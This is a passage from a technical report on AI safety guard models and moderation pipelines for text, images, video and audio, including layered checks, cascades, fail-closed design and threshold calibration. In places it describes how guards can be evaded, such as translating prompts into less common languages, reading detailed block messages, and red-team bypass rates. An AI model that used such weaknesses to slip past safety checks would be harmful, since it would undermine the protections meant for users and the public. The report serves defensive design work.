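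NVIDIA compared the same model with reasoning on and off under policies written for particular settings. The average F1 was 0.85 both times, but reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in a games scenario and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in a film scenario. With reasoning on, the model also did slightly better on tax rules and did worse on general safety rules. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend direct labels for live traffic and present reasoning as an aid to audits.

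In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) ran a closer comparison at the software company FutureAGI. For each of four kinds of violation, they trained versions of the same model on the same examples but with different output formats. The figures below are F1 scores on violating items, in per cent, across all the media tested.

| Category | Label only | Reasoning, then label | Label, then explanation |
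|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | 83.9 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| Sexism | 89.6 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| Privacy | 68.6 | 60.5 | 65.1 |
| Prompt injection | 95.8 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

The model did worse in all four categories when it reasoned before giving a label than when it gave the label alone. After reviewing the outputs, the researchers suggested that speculative reasoning sometimes led the model to a less accurate verdict. Adding an explanation after the label helped only with sexism, which they considered the most nuanced category.

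*OmniGuard* reports a conflicting result. Its developers trained one version on labels alone and another on labels plus written critiques. The critiques raised average F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points for text, images, video and audio. They helped more on mixed media, where training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the starting model on two of three tests. The starting model, critiques and tests all differed from FutureAGI's, so it is unclear why the results disagree.

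The 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't settle the question either. That model is almost seven times the size of Shieldstral and received a written policy for each category, and either difference could explain a lead of less than three points.

Developers who use reasoning can probably make it shorter. Zhu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni with a reward that penalised long reasoning only when the verdicts were correct. The average output of their larger model fell from about 280 tokens (words or word fragments) to 177, with almost no change in F1. They did not report results for a version that gave labels alone, so it is unclear whether the remaining reasoning was useful.

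Shorter outputs matter because users are delayed when a product waits for the model's reasoning. FutureAGI's preferred format avoids most of this delay by putting the label first. For images, the label typically arrived after 107 milliseconds and the full explanation after 738 milliseconds, so a product could block an image before the model finished writing the explanation.

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni both learned to explain their verdicts from texts written by a larger "teacher" model, which was given the correct label and asked to write the reasoning that led to it. The guards may therefore have learned to write convincing justifications that don't reflect how they reach a verdict. Auditors can still use an explanation to spot an obvious error, such as a toy described as a gun, but a sensible explanation is not evidence that the verdict is right.

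### Video as more than a pile of pictures

The easiest way to check a video is to take some frames, run an image guard on each, and flag the video if any frame fails. Zhu and colleagues tested image guards on video this way, using 16 evenly spaced frames. In a ten-minute video, that is one frame about every 37 seconds, so a ten-second scene can easily fall between two frames.

Checking more frames per video would catch more scenes but also cause more false alarms. If an image guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless frames, and its mistakes are independent across frames, it will flag 28% of harmless videos when it checks 16 frames of each (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Frames from one video resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 2%.

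Some harms in a video become apparent only across several frames. A tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, for example, may show steps that look harmless individually and become instructions only in sequence. Both OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni therefore take a video as a single input, though that input is only a sample of the original. During training, GuardReasoner-Omni received one frame per second up to a limit of 128, so a video longer than about two minutes could not be sampled at that rate throughout. Each frame had at most about 50,000 pixels, compared with 1.6 million for a still image. Small print, or facial details that suggest someone's age, could be lost at that resolution.

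The larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni, with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 81.2% on five video test sets. The same team's earlier image guard scored 71.3% at best, using 16 frames. Part of the improvement may be because three of the five datasets also supplied training examples for GuardReasoner-Omni. On FVC, which supplied none, the larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni scored 69.1%, compared with 62.7% for the larger version of the earlier guard.

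The results also depend heavily on the kind of video. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 95.9% and 89.9% on two collections of filmed violence and crime, but 57.9% on SafeSora, which comes from research on text-to-video generators. *OmniGuard* reports that its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.8% on SafeSora and 90.9% on another video set, SafeWatch-Bench. The two papers may have used SafeSora differently, but both report their lowest video score on it. SafeSora is the more relevant test for a company checking a video generator's output, and neither guard scores well enough on it to be used alone.

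A single model for every medium can also be less accurate than a specialist. Zhu and colleagues compared GuardReasoner-Omni with SafeWatch, a guard built only for video, on three datasets, and SafeWatch was more accurate on two of them. On one of those two, a collection of crime footage, SafeWatch scored 96.4% and GuardReasoner-Omni scored 89.7%.

### Speech, transcripts and tone

A company that already has a good text guard can check speech by transcribing it first. This adds little expense and lets every product apply the same written rules to typed and spoken words. But a transcript omits the speaker's tone and background noise, and it may garble overlapping speech. "I know where you live" can be a threat or a friendly reply to an offer of directions, and a text guard can't distinguish the two from the words alone.

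Avinash and colleagues give this loss as a reason to train Protect on sound directly. They had almost no labelled recordings, so they made their own by having speech software read their text examples aloud. They varied the accent, speed, style and emotion, and added noise such as traffic or café chatter to some clips. Each clip kept the label of the original text.

This last step undermines the purpose. A harmless sentence has the same label whether the voice is calm or furious, so training rewards the model for ignoring tone. The researchers intended the variation to make the model focus on meaning. Their results can show that Protect works with different voices and noise, but not that it recognises a threatening tone.

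The label-only version of Protect also did worse on speech than on nearly the same examples as text in all four categories. F1 on violating items fell from 82.7% for text to 76.7% for speech in the toxicity category, and from 69.3% to 60.4% in privacy. On this test, the classifier would probably have done at least as well with an accurate transcript as with the audio.

Classifiers can also score much higher on synthesised speech than on other recordings. OmniGuard's larger model had an F1 of 87.8% on a text safety test converted to speech, but only 43.7% on the English part of MuTox, a collection of speech labelled for toxicity. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 45.4% on MuTox, even though its training data included MuTox examples. The two test sets also differ in subject matter, so synthesised speech may not fully explain the gap.

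This weakness doesn't show in GuardReasoner-Omni's average of 86.0% across five audio sets. A general model with no special safety training scored 99.8% on two of those sets, so they were too easy for their scores to distinguish good guards from mediocre ones.

OmniGuard trained its model several times, each time leaving out one medium and then testing the model on it. F1 fell by between 1.5 and 3.4 points for text, images and video, and did not fall for audio. Labelled text can therefore partly make up for missing speech data when the harm lies in the words, but teaching a model to recognise a menacing tone still requires recordings that people have listened to and labelled.

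### Who labels the examples

Guard models depend on labels that are often wrong or at least disputed. When Avinash and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro review 48,218 labelled texts, its ratings differed from the original labels in 20.9% of cases. In 9,738 of these 10,079 cases, the original dataset marked the text as a violation and Gemini rated it acceptable. The researchers blame keyword-based labelling, which ignores context. A guard trained on the original labels would have learned to block many harmless messages.

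The corrections gave Protect an advantage over its rivals in testing. The 48,218 texts included the test items, so the researchers judged Protect partly against labels influenced by the model that had helped to train it. On toxic text, Protect's F1 was 82.7% and Llama Guard 4's was 37.6%, but some of that gap may reflect different definitions of toxicity.

Shieldstral's developers also used a language model to filter their labels. If many guards learn from labels filtered by a few large models, those guards may make the same mistakes as the large models. A second guard in the same pipeline would then catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than its separate test scores suggest.

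### Several images, less common languages and severe harms

Image guards usually accept only one image. Nemotron 3.5 has this limit, so it cannot check a multi-page document all at once, and it cannot check video or audio. An engineer could check each page separately, but weapon instructions spread over several pages may look harmless when each page is judged individually. Llama Guard 4 does accept several images.

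The models that take every medium have gaps too. Zhu and colleagues tested GuardReasoner-Omni on seven of the fifteen possible combinations of text, image, video and audio: each medium alone, and text paired with each of the other three. They did not test audio with an image, so the results don't cover an ordinary voice-assistant request such as a spoken question about a photograph.

Performance also varies by language. *Shieldstral* reports that its own model's F1 on harmful prompts fell from 91.4% in English to 55.5% in Indonesian, while OmniGuard's fell from 85.0% to 31.1%. Nemotron 3.5 scored higher in Indonesian, at 77.0%, although NVIDIA did not train it on that language. Someone may be able to get past an English-centred guard just by translating a prompt, so a company should measure recall in every language its products accept.

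The shortage of data is worse for severe violations. NVIDIA generates synthetic examples for categories where real ones are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce. Models used to prepare training data may also refuse to process such material. The teacher model for GuardReasoner-Omni rejected some training samples under its own safety policy, so the researchers passed them to a different model. Rejected samples are likely to include some of the most important content for training a guard.

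*Shieldstral* gives separate scores for some severe categories, but only for text. Its F1 was 89.9% on texts about child sexual abuse material and 93.6% on those about weapons of mass destruction, while gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.8% and 96.6%. A language model wrote these texts to fit the category definitions. A knowledgeable person who wanted help with a pathogen would probably describe the work as ordinary research, and these scores do not show how often a guard would detect such disguised requests.

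The results for images are even less informative about severe harm, because the usual test sets cover broad categories such as violence and sexual content. A guard can score well on them by recognising nudity, even if it cannot detect whether the naked person is real. Child sexual abuse images require a dedicated classifier, because ordinary developers cannot lawfully collect the pictures to train one. For sexual images of real adults, a company could build a lawful test set by photographing consenting adults and asking its own generator to undress them. This would take time and careful handling, but a high average F1 on public test sets cannot replace it.

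## Placing checks before and after generation

A guard model can check a request before the main model generates a result, check the result afterwards, or do both. Refusing a request before generation saves computation, but the guard has to predict what the main model would produce. It has better evidence when it can examine the result itself. OpenAI uses both checks in its image products, and its tests provide a rare measure of how much each contributes.

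### Four steps in OpenAI's image pipeline

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the same sequence that OpenAI used for Images 2.5 in September: refusal, an input check, generation and an output check. The refusal and the two checks each rely on different evidence.

| Guardrail | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The user's request |
| Input check | All the text and any uploaded pictures |
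| Output check | The finished picture |

OpenAI used specialised classifiers at the refusal step in Images 2.0 and a language model's policy checks in 2.5. A single guard model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks both inputs and outputs. This keeps the two checks consistent, but a kind of picture that the model misjudges as an input may also get past it as an output.

Checks before and after generation can each catch problems that the other misses. "A woman walking out of the sea" is a harmless request, but the generator might draw her naked, and only an output check can catch that. If someone instead uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, the result may look like any other nude, but the uploaded photograph is strong evidence that the person is real. An output check for sexual images of real people should therefore receive the original photograph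 as well as the result.

The product also has to report that it has blocked a picture. *API Issue*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an error message that gives the stage of the block (output) and the category (sexual). These details help a product team work out whether the prompt or the picture caused the block, but they give an attacker the same information.

The customer had asked for six images and received none. If a check wrongly flags 2% of harmless images, and one flag withholds a whole batch of six, about 11% of harmless batches will fail (1 − 0.98⁶, assuming independent mistakes). For most categories, returning the images that passed would be better.

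### What each layer adds

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts it had written to provoke violations. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted the picture as violating if the consensus was that it broke the policy. OpenAI then measured whether the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught the violations, using the same set of violating images for both. The test therefore included some pictures from prompts that the live product would have refused.

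The layers overlap, so adding their catches together would count many images twice. OpenAI instead takes everything the image layer caught and adds only what the prompt layer caught alone:

combined detection = caught by the image layer + caught only by the prompt layer

In instant mode, this is 658 of 685 violating images (598 + 60), or 96.1%. For thinking mode, OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once to collect enough violations.

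| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In instant mode, the prompt layer caught 529 images, a recall of 77.2%, but this overstates how many catches it added because the image layer also caught 469 of them. Removing the prompt layer would still have raised the number of missed images from 27 to 87, while removing the image layer would have raised it to 156. In live use, the prompt layer would also have saved money by refusing those 529 requests before the generator ran.

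The prompt layer did much worse in thinking mode, probably because the requests that still produced violations in that mode were the hardest to detect from their wording.

These figures do not separate the check on uploaded pictures from the check on generated ones, so a company cannot use them to decide whether it needs both. The grader is itself an AI model, and if it misses the same violations as the image layer, those violations are not counted and the layer's recall looks better than it is.

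### Why recall figures do not multiply

Suppose two checks each catch 90% of 1,000 violating images. If their mistakes are independent, the second check catches 90 of the 100 images that the first misses. Ten get through, or 1%. If both checks fail on exactly the same images, the second catches none of those 100, and 10% get through. The general formula is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those also missed by the second

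Engineers cannot work out the last term from a check's overall recall. They have to measure it by running the second check on the items that the first one missed.

In OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 in instant mode, the prompt layer missed 23% of all 685 violating images, but 31% (27) of the 87 that the image layer missed. If the two layers failed independently, about 20 images would have got past both instead of 27. The layers therefore tended to fail on the same images, though the difference is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

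In thinking mode, the layers together missed 58 images, compared with about 56 expected if they had failed independently. The combined miss rate was high because each layer was weaker in this mode, and correlation between the layers contributed little.

The layers' failures were probably this close to independent because one layer checks text and the other checks images. But OpenAI reports each layer's results only for all categories combined, from violence to sexual content, so the two layers could fail together much more often on one severe category without much effect on the total.

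Two checks are more likely to fail on the same cases if developers trained them on the same labels, built them from the same general model or gave them a rule with the same gap. An attacker can also search for a request that defeats every check. Multiplying the checks' miss rates to estimate a combined rate is therefore especially misleading for severe violations, which some people will work hard to obtain.

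Adding a check also adds false alarms. If either of two checks can block an image and each wrongly flags 2% of harmless images, together they will block up to 4% of them. A second check that catches mostly the same harmful images as the first can increase over-refusal while adding very little protection.

### Hostile test prompts and ordinary use

OpenAI reported the outcome of each hostile prompt it ran on Images 2.5, which uses two models, Sunburst and Flare. It ran the same prompts on Images 2.0 for comparison.

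| Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

A picture counts as "shown" if the safeguards would have let it through. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI designed every prompt to produce a violation, whereas most people ask for things like logos and birthday cards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its products. It would be meaningless to apply the 1.09% rate to all of them, which would give about 44 million violating images a week. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, the figure would be about 44,000, but that proportion is invented, and the test provides no way to estimate the real one.

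The same rate can also understate what a determined person can achieve. Someone who makes 50 attempts, each with an independent 1.09% chance of success, has a 42% chance of getting at least one violating picture. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance is much lower for someone who repeats a prompt that the checks reliably catch, and may be higher for someone who learns from each refusal.

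OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in the share of violating pictures shown. For sexual content, the shares were 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0. Those percentages match one, two and four prompts out of 193, so the apparent improvement over Images 2.0 is probably a difference of only two or three pictures.

The results vary more by category. Both 2.5 models did worst on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where Sunburst showed a violating picture for 2.86% of prompts and Flare for 3.27%. The safeguards stopped about 78% of the Sunburst prompts in this category that did not end in a harmless picture, compared with 99% in the sexual category. Nudity is usually easy to see, but a guard may have to understand a diagram to recognise that it would help someone commit a crime.

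Results from different system cards are hard to compare. Images 2.0 showed violating pictures in under 0.9% of cases according to its own card, but in 1.64% according to the card for 2.5. The prompts, grading or safeguards may have changed in between.

The same caution applies to Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report on the release and its system card, OpenAI tested the new models with 3,077 hostile prompts. Violating images got through in 1.72% of cases for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare. Both rates are higher than those for 2.5, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference between the new and old versions.

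### Video, sound and animation

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes an earlier pipeline for a product that generates video with sound. Classifiers examine the prompt and can block generation. After generation, OpenAI checks the video's frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. Dedicated classifiers look for CSAM, and a multimodal guard model applies the other policies. The transcript matters because someone could put a spoken threat or extremist speech over harmless footage.

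To test these checks, OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the video model that it had trained to be helpful without refusing. The results therefore measure how well the checks work without the model's own refusals.

| Category | Unsafe content missed | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
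| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |

The self-harm check caught the most violations but also blocked more harmless content than any other check (5.4%). High recall in this category may therefore mean blocking videos meant to discourage self-harm. The figures combine the results for frames, descriptions and transcripts, so a company can't tell how much worse the checks would perform without the transcript.

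OpenAI also reduced what it had to check. At launch, Sora 2 did not accept uploaded videos, restricted uploads of realistic photographs of people and would not generate public figures from text. Users could put a real person in a video only if that person had opted in through the cameo feature. Removing an input is more reliable than checking it, but it prevents legitimate uses, such as editing one's own holiday video.

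Images 2.6 can produce animated GIFs. Arab 48 reports that OpenAI added controls for them, some stricter than those for still images, because a violation can come from the motion itself or the order of the frames. An arm that appears to be waving in one frame may be giving a Nazi salute when the frames play in sequence. OpenAI acknowledges that such violations remain hard to detect. Users can also edit individual frames, so an output check should examine the whole animation again after each edit.

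### How a cascade saves money

Running a large guard model on every item is expensive. A cascade avoids this by screening everything with a cheap check and sending only what that check flags to the costly one. The average cost per item is:

c = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of items the cheap check passes on to the expensive one. Suppose the cheap check costs $100 per million images, the expensive one costs $2,000, and the cheap check passes on 5% of images. The cascade then costs $100 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $200 per million images, a tenth of the cost of running the expensive check on all of them.

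The saving depends on f, which changes with the traffic. If a trend for swimsuit pictures pushed f to 40%, the same cascade would cost $900 per million. Engineers need enough spare capacity for such surges, or the second check will slow down when more items need it.

A cascade lowers recall, whereas an extra layer that can block items by itself can raise it by catching what the first layer misses. In a cascade, the more compute-intensive check examines only the items that the lighter check flags, so it cannot catch violations that the lighter check misses. If the lighter check flags 98% of violations and the second check confirms 95% of those, overall recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

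Engineers should set the first check to flag generously, because a false alarm at that stage adds a little computing and delay, but the user is refused only if the second check also flags the content. A company can use this kind of cascade within each layer, for example one for requests and another for finished pictures, and still benefit from having two layers.

### Anthropic's cascade for text

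*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented cascade, which handles text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first step was to replace separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads the user's prompt and then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it. Seeing the whole exchange helps because a reply that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the two it replaced.

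Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It cost about a third as much to run and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier's cost, c₂, is 1, the total cost is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which agrees with the share they report. Halving the traffic passed on would reduce the total by only 12%, while halving the cost of the first stage would reduce it by 38%.

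In the production version, they used a linear probe as the first stage, which adds almost no computation. The probe takes a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its reply. By their estimate, a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

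| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The two-classifier cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A newer model and better engineering accounted for a factor of three, and cascading itself for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

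Anthropic measured the production system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The system would have refused about one request in 2,000. For each exchange the full system would have refused, the probe flagged roughly 110 for further checking, which would be intolerable if every flag meant a refusal.

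Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. The improvement looks smaller in their own comparison, where the older design refused 0.073% of requests. The production system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Some of the refused requests may have broken the policy, so none of these figures is a false-positive rate.

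The cheaper cascade does not seem to have caught fewer attacks. Human testers found one serious way past it in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for the other three systems. Anthropic ran these tests and reported the results itself, although the testers worked through a bounty programme supported by the security company HackerOne. The tests cover only one group of harms in text, so they only indirectly support using a similar cascade on pictures.

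The study also found that, on a set of attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe needs almost no extra compute. Two checks that work differently can therefore be a better choice than two similar ones, which may be more likely to miss the same attacks.

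Probes are harder to standardise than separate classifiers. A developer must train a new probe for each protected model, and a company that rents a model through another firm's interface usually cannot access the internal numbers a probe needs. Such a company can still use a small separate classifier as its first stage for every model.

### Delay and streaming

Chat products usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. If the output check waits for the complete answer, the user may wait many seconds for the first word. If the check runs while the model is writing, the product can stop the answer partway through, as Anthropic's system does, but the user may already have read or copied the beginning.

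A product can reduce this risk by displaying text slightly after the model generates it. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the product holds back the latest 100, the answer starts two seconds late, but the check can stop those 100 tokens before anyone reads them. The delay is reasonable for questions about pathogens but would be annoying in a conversation about recipes. A live voice assistant needs a similar delay because it cannot take back words it has spoken.

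A classifier that checks unfinished text also needs different training. An answer about dangerous chemistry may begin with two harmless paragraphs, but a human label usually applies to the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe without penalising it for treating such an opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, because a single odd word could otherwise cut off a legitimate answer.

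Pictures are easier to check, because the product can hold back the finished file until the check is complete. OpenAI says Flare can generate a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. Waiting for a label from FutureAGI's guard model would add less than 2% to that time, and waiting for its full explanation would add about 12%. But a product that shows previews during generation has to check those too, or the user may see a violation before the output check starts.

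A cascade's average delay follows the same formula as its cost. If the first check takes 50 milliseconds, the second takes 700, and 5% of items go on to the second, the average delay is 85 milliseconds. Most users wait only 50 milliseconds, though, while 5% wait 750.

A product can also hide the delay of the input check by starting generation at the same time and discarding the picture if the check flags the request. This wastes computing on refused requests. It is also a bad idea where the request might produce CSAM, because the company's system will still have made the picture, even if it is then deleted.

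### When a check is unavailable

A check can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The product must then either block the item, which engineers call failing closed, or let it continue unchecked, which they call failing open. OpenAI does not state in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 whether its products fail closed or open.

Even when checks are reliable, a large system will often have to decide whether to block a request or process it without one of them. Suppose every image has to pass a refusal check, an input check and an output check, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one will be unavailable for about 0.3% of requests. At 4 billion images a week, that is about 12 million requests either blocked for no good reason or processed with a check missing.

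When a check for severe violations fails to run, the product should block the content. A user who loses a picture during an outage can ask for it again later, but a victim may never be able to undo the harm. Letting unchecked content through would also give attackers a reason to cause outages, for example by uploading huge files that make the check time out. The product should therefore block after a timeout, just as it would after a crash.

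The argument for continuing when a check stops working is that blocking can also hurt people. A blind person may depend on an app that describes medicine labels, and someone in distress may be talking to a support service late at night. Engineers can sometimes avoid choosing between blocking and continuing by running a standby copy of the check or falling back on a simpler one with a stricter threshold. They can also switch off only the riskiest features. An image product could suspend editing of uploaded photographs but still draw charts, provided its other checks work. A support service could display a fixed message with emergency numbers.

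For minor harms, such as swearing in a chat app for adults, a product can reasonably continue and save the item for a later check. This check helps only if someone can still undo the harm, for example by deleting a public comment. It cannot recover a sexual image the user has already downloaded.

The safety policy should record this choice for each category, so that engineers do not have to make it during an outage. The invented rule on sexual images of real people would need two more fixed values:

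```yaml
check_timeout_ms: 2000
on_check_unavailable: block
```

The two-second limit is also invented. If it is too short, the product will block harmless pictures whenever traffic is heavy, and product teams will ask for exceptions. Engineers should base it on the delays they measure when traffic is heaviest.

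## Setting thresholds when severe violations are rare

A check that produces a score needs a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce missed violations increases false alarms, and vice versa. When violations are very rare, even a check with excellent test results will produce mostly false alarms.

### Ten thousand false alarms for 95 violations

In this invented example, a company's products generate 10 million images a day, and 100 of them (1 in 100,000) are severe violations. An output check has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A second check examines the flagged images and keeps 98% of the true violations and 1% of the false alarms.

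| | Violating | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All images | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | 93 | about 100 | 48% |

The first check misses only 5 violations, but fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct. The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, is:

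precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here f is 100 times b, so there are about 100 false alarms for every violation. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision. The same false-positive rate lowers precision much less when violations are more common. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that at a base rate of 0.1%, about half the flags would be false.

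The second check makes human review feasible. At one minute per picture, reviewing everything the first check flags would take about 168 hours a day, while reviewing only the pictures that both checks flag would take about three. As in any cascade, the second check also lowers overall recall, here to about 93%.

This calculation assumes that the checks make mistakes independently. That is optimistic, because the harmless images the first check flags are the ones that look most like violations. If the second check also flagged 10% of these images instead of 1%, precision would be about 8.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on general tasks, found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

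### Putting a price on each mistake

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a picture breaks the rule, C_false the cost of blocking a harmless picture and C_miss the cost of letting a violating one through. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are:

- blocking: (1 − p) × C_false
- allowing: p × C_miss

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

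block when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the company should block a picture that has even a 0.2% chance of being harmful. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

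The rule also shows when the second check is worth using. The second check clears about 9,900 false alarms but also 1.9 real violations, so a picture it clears has about a 0.02% chance of being a violation. That is below the 0.1% threshold, so the company should let the picture through. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 1,000, the first check alone causes about 15,000 units of harm a day, and the two together cause about 7,000. If the company judged a miss to be more than about 5,200 times worse than a false alarm, it should block everything the first check flags.

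A sufficiently inaccurate check can even be worse than none. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares moderators using this formula for the average cost per item:

cost = (1 − b) × false-positive rate + b × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With b at 1 in 100,000 and λ at 1,000, the expected harm per image without a check is equivalent to 0.01 false alarms. A check with 95% recall is therefore worth using only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.95%. The nine general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison had false-positive rates from 5.7% to 84.8%. Hu tested them on text benchmarks that include harmless items chosen to look harmful, so their rates on everyday requests are probably lower, but a company would have to show this before using one to screen for rare harms.

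Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, a company might count the time reviewers spend on false alarms but forget the time they spend on correct flags. The rule requires the difference in cost between the check acting and not acting, calculated separately for harmless and violating pictures.

### Scores that mean what they say

The cost rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 10% of items a check scores at 0.1 violate the policy, about 90% of items it scores at 0.9 do, and so on. Guard models are often poorly calibrated even when they are good at separating harmful from harmless content.

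The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's verdicts into bands by confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this for nine guard models on public text benchmarks. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for responses, and the models tended to be overconfident. On a set of jailbreak prompts, a guard called WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points, so a high F1 does not show that a model's confidence scores can be used as probabilities.

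Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard, a newer model presented in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in given the label "safe" and then the label "unsafe". It chooses the label that makes the hidden words easier to predict. LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 8.75 points, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, although the largest Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones.

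Even an error of 8.75 points is far too large for a threshold of 0.1%. The average is also a poor guide to scores near that threshold, because most items may score elsewhere. A company should measure calibration in the narrow range around the threshold it will use.

Developers can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the gap between a model's "yes" and "no" logits by a number T fitted on labelled examples. In the earlier Shieldstral example, a gap of 1.5 gave a score of 0.82. With T at 3, the gap becomes 0.5 and the score 0.62. Hu found that six general-purpose models needed a T between 2.7 and 9.0, and that scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

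Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot help a model tell apart items it already confuses. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text. One detector gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 1.07%. Scaling made these scores less extreme, but the detector still missed all of these attacks at a threshold of 0.5.

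A correction fitted on one source of data may also fail on another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on a second. The effect on calibration error was mixed, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers in all four settings. Image guard models could have the same problem when a company moves them from a test set to live traffic.

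### Correcting for the base rate

Most test sets contain far more violations than real traffic. If half the test items are violations, a score of 0.99 can be perfectly calibrated on the test and wildly wrong in use. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

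real odds = odds from the score × (odds of a violation in real traffic ÷ odds of a violation in the test set)

On a balanced test set, where the odds of a violation are 1 to 1, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. In the hypothetical company's traffic, the odds of a violation are 1 to 99,999 before scoring, so the same score means odds of 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%.

For this guard, a real probability of 0.1% corresponds to a score of about 0.99. Setting the threshold at a score of 0.001 instead could block huge numbers of harmless pictures. The conversion assumes that only the proportion of violations differs between the test set and real use. If real violations look different from those in the test set, the company needs new labelled examples.

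### When scores are too coarse

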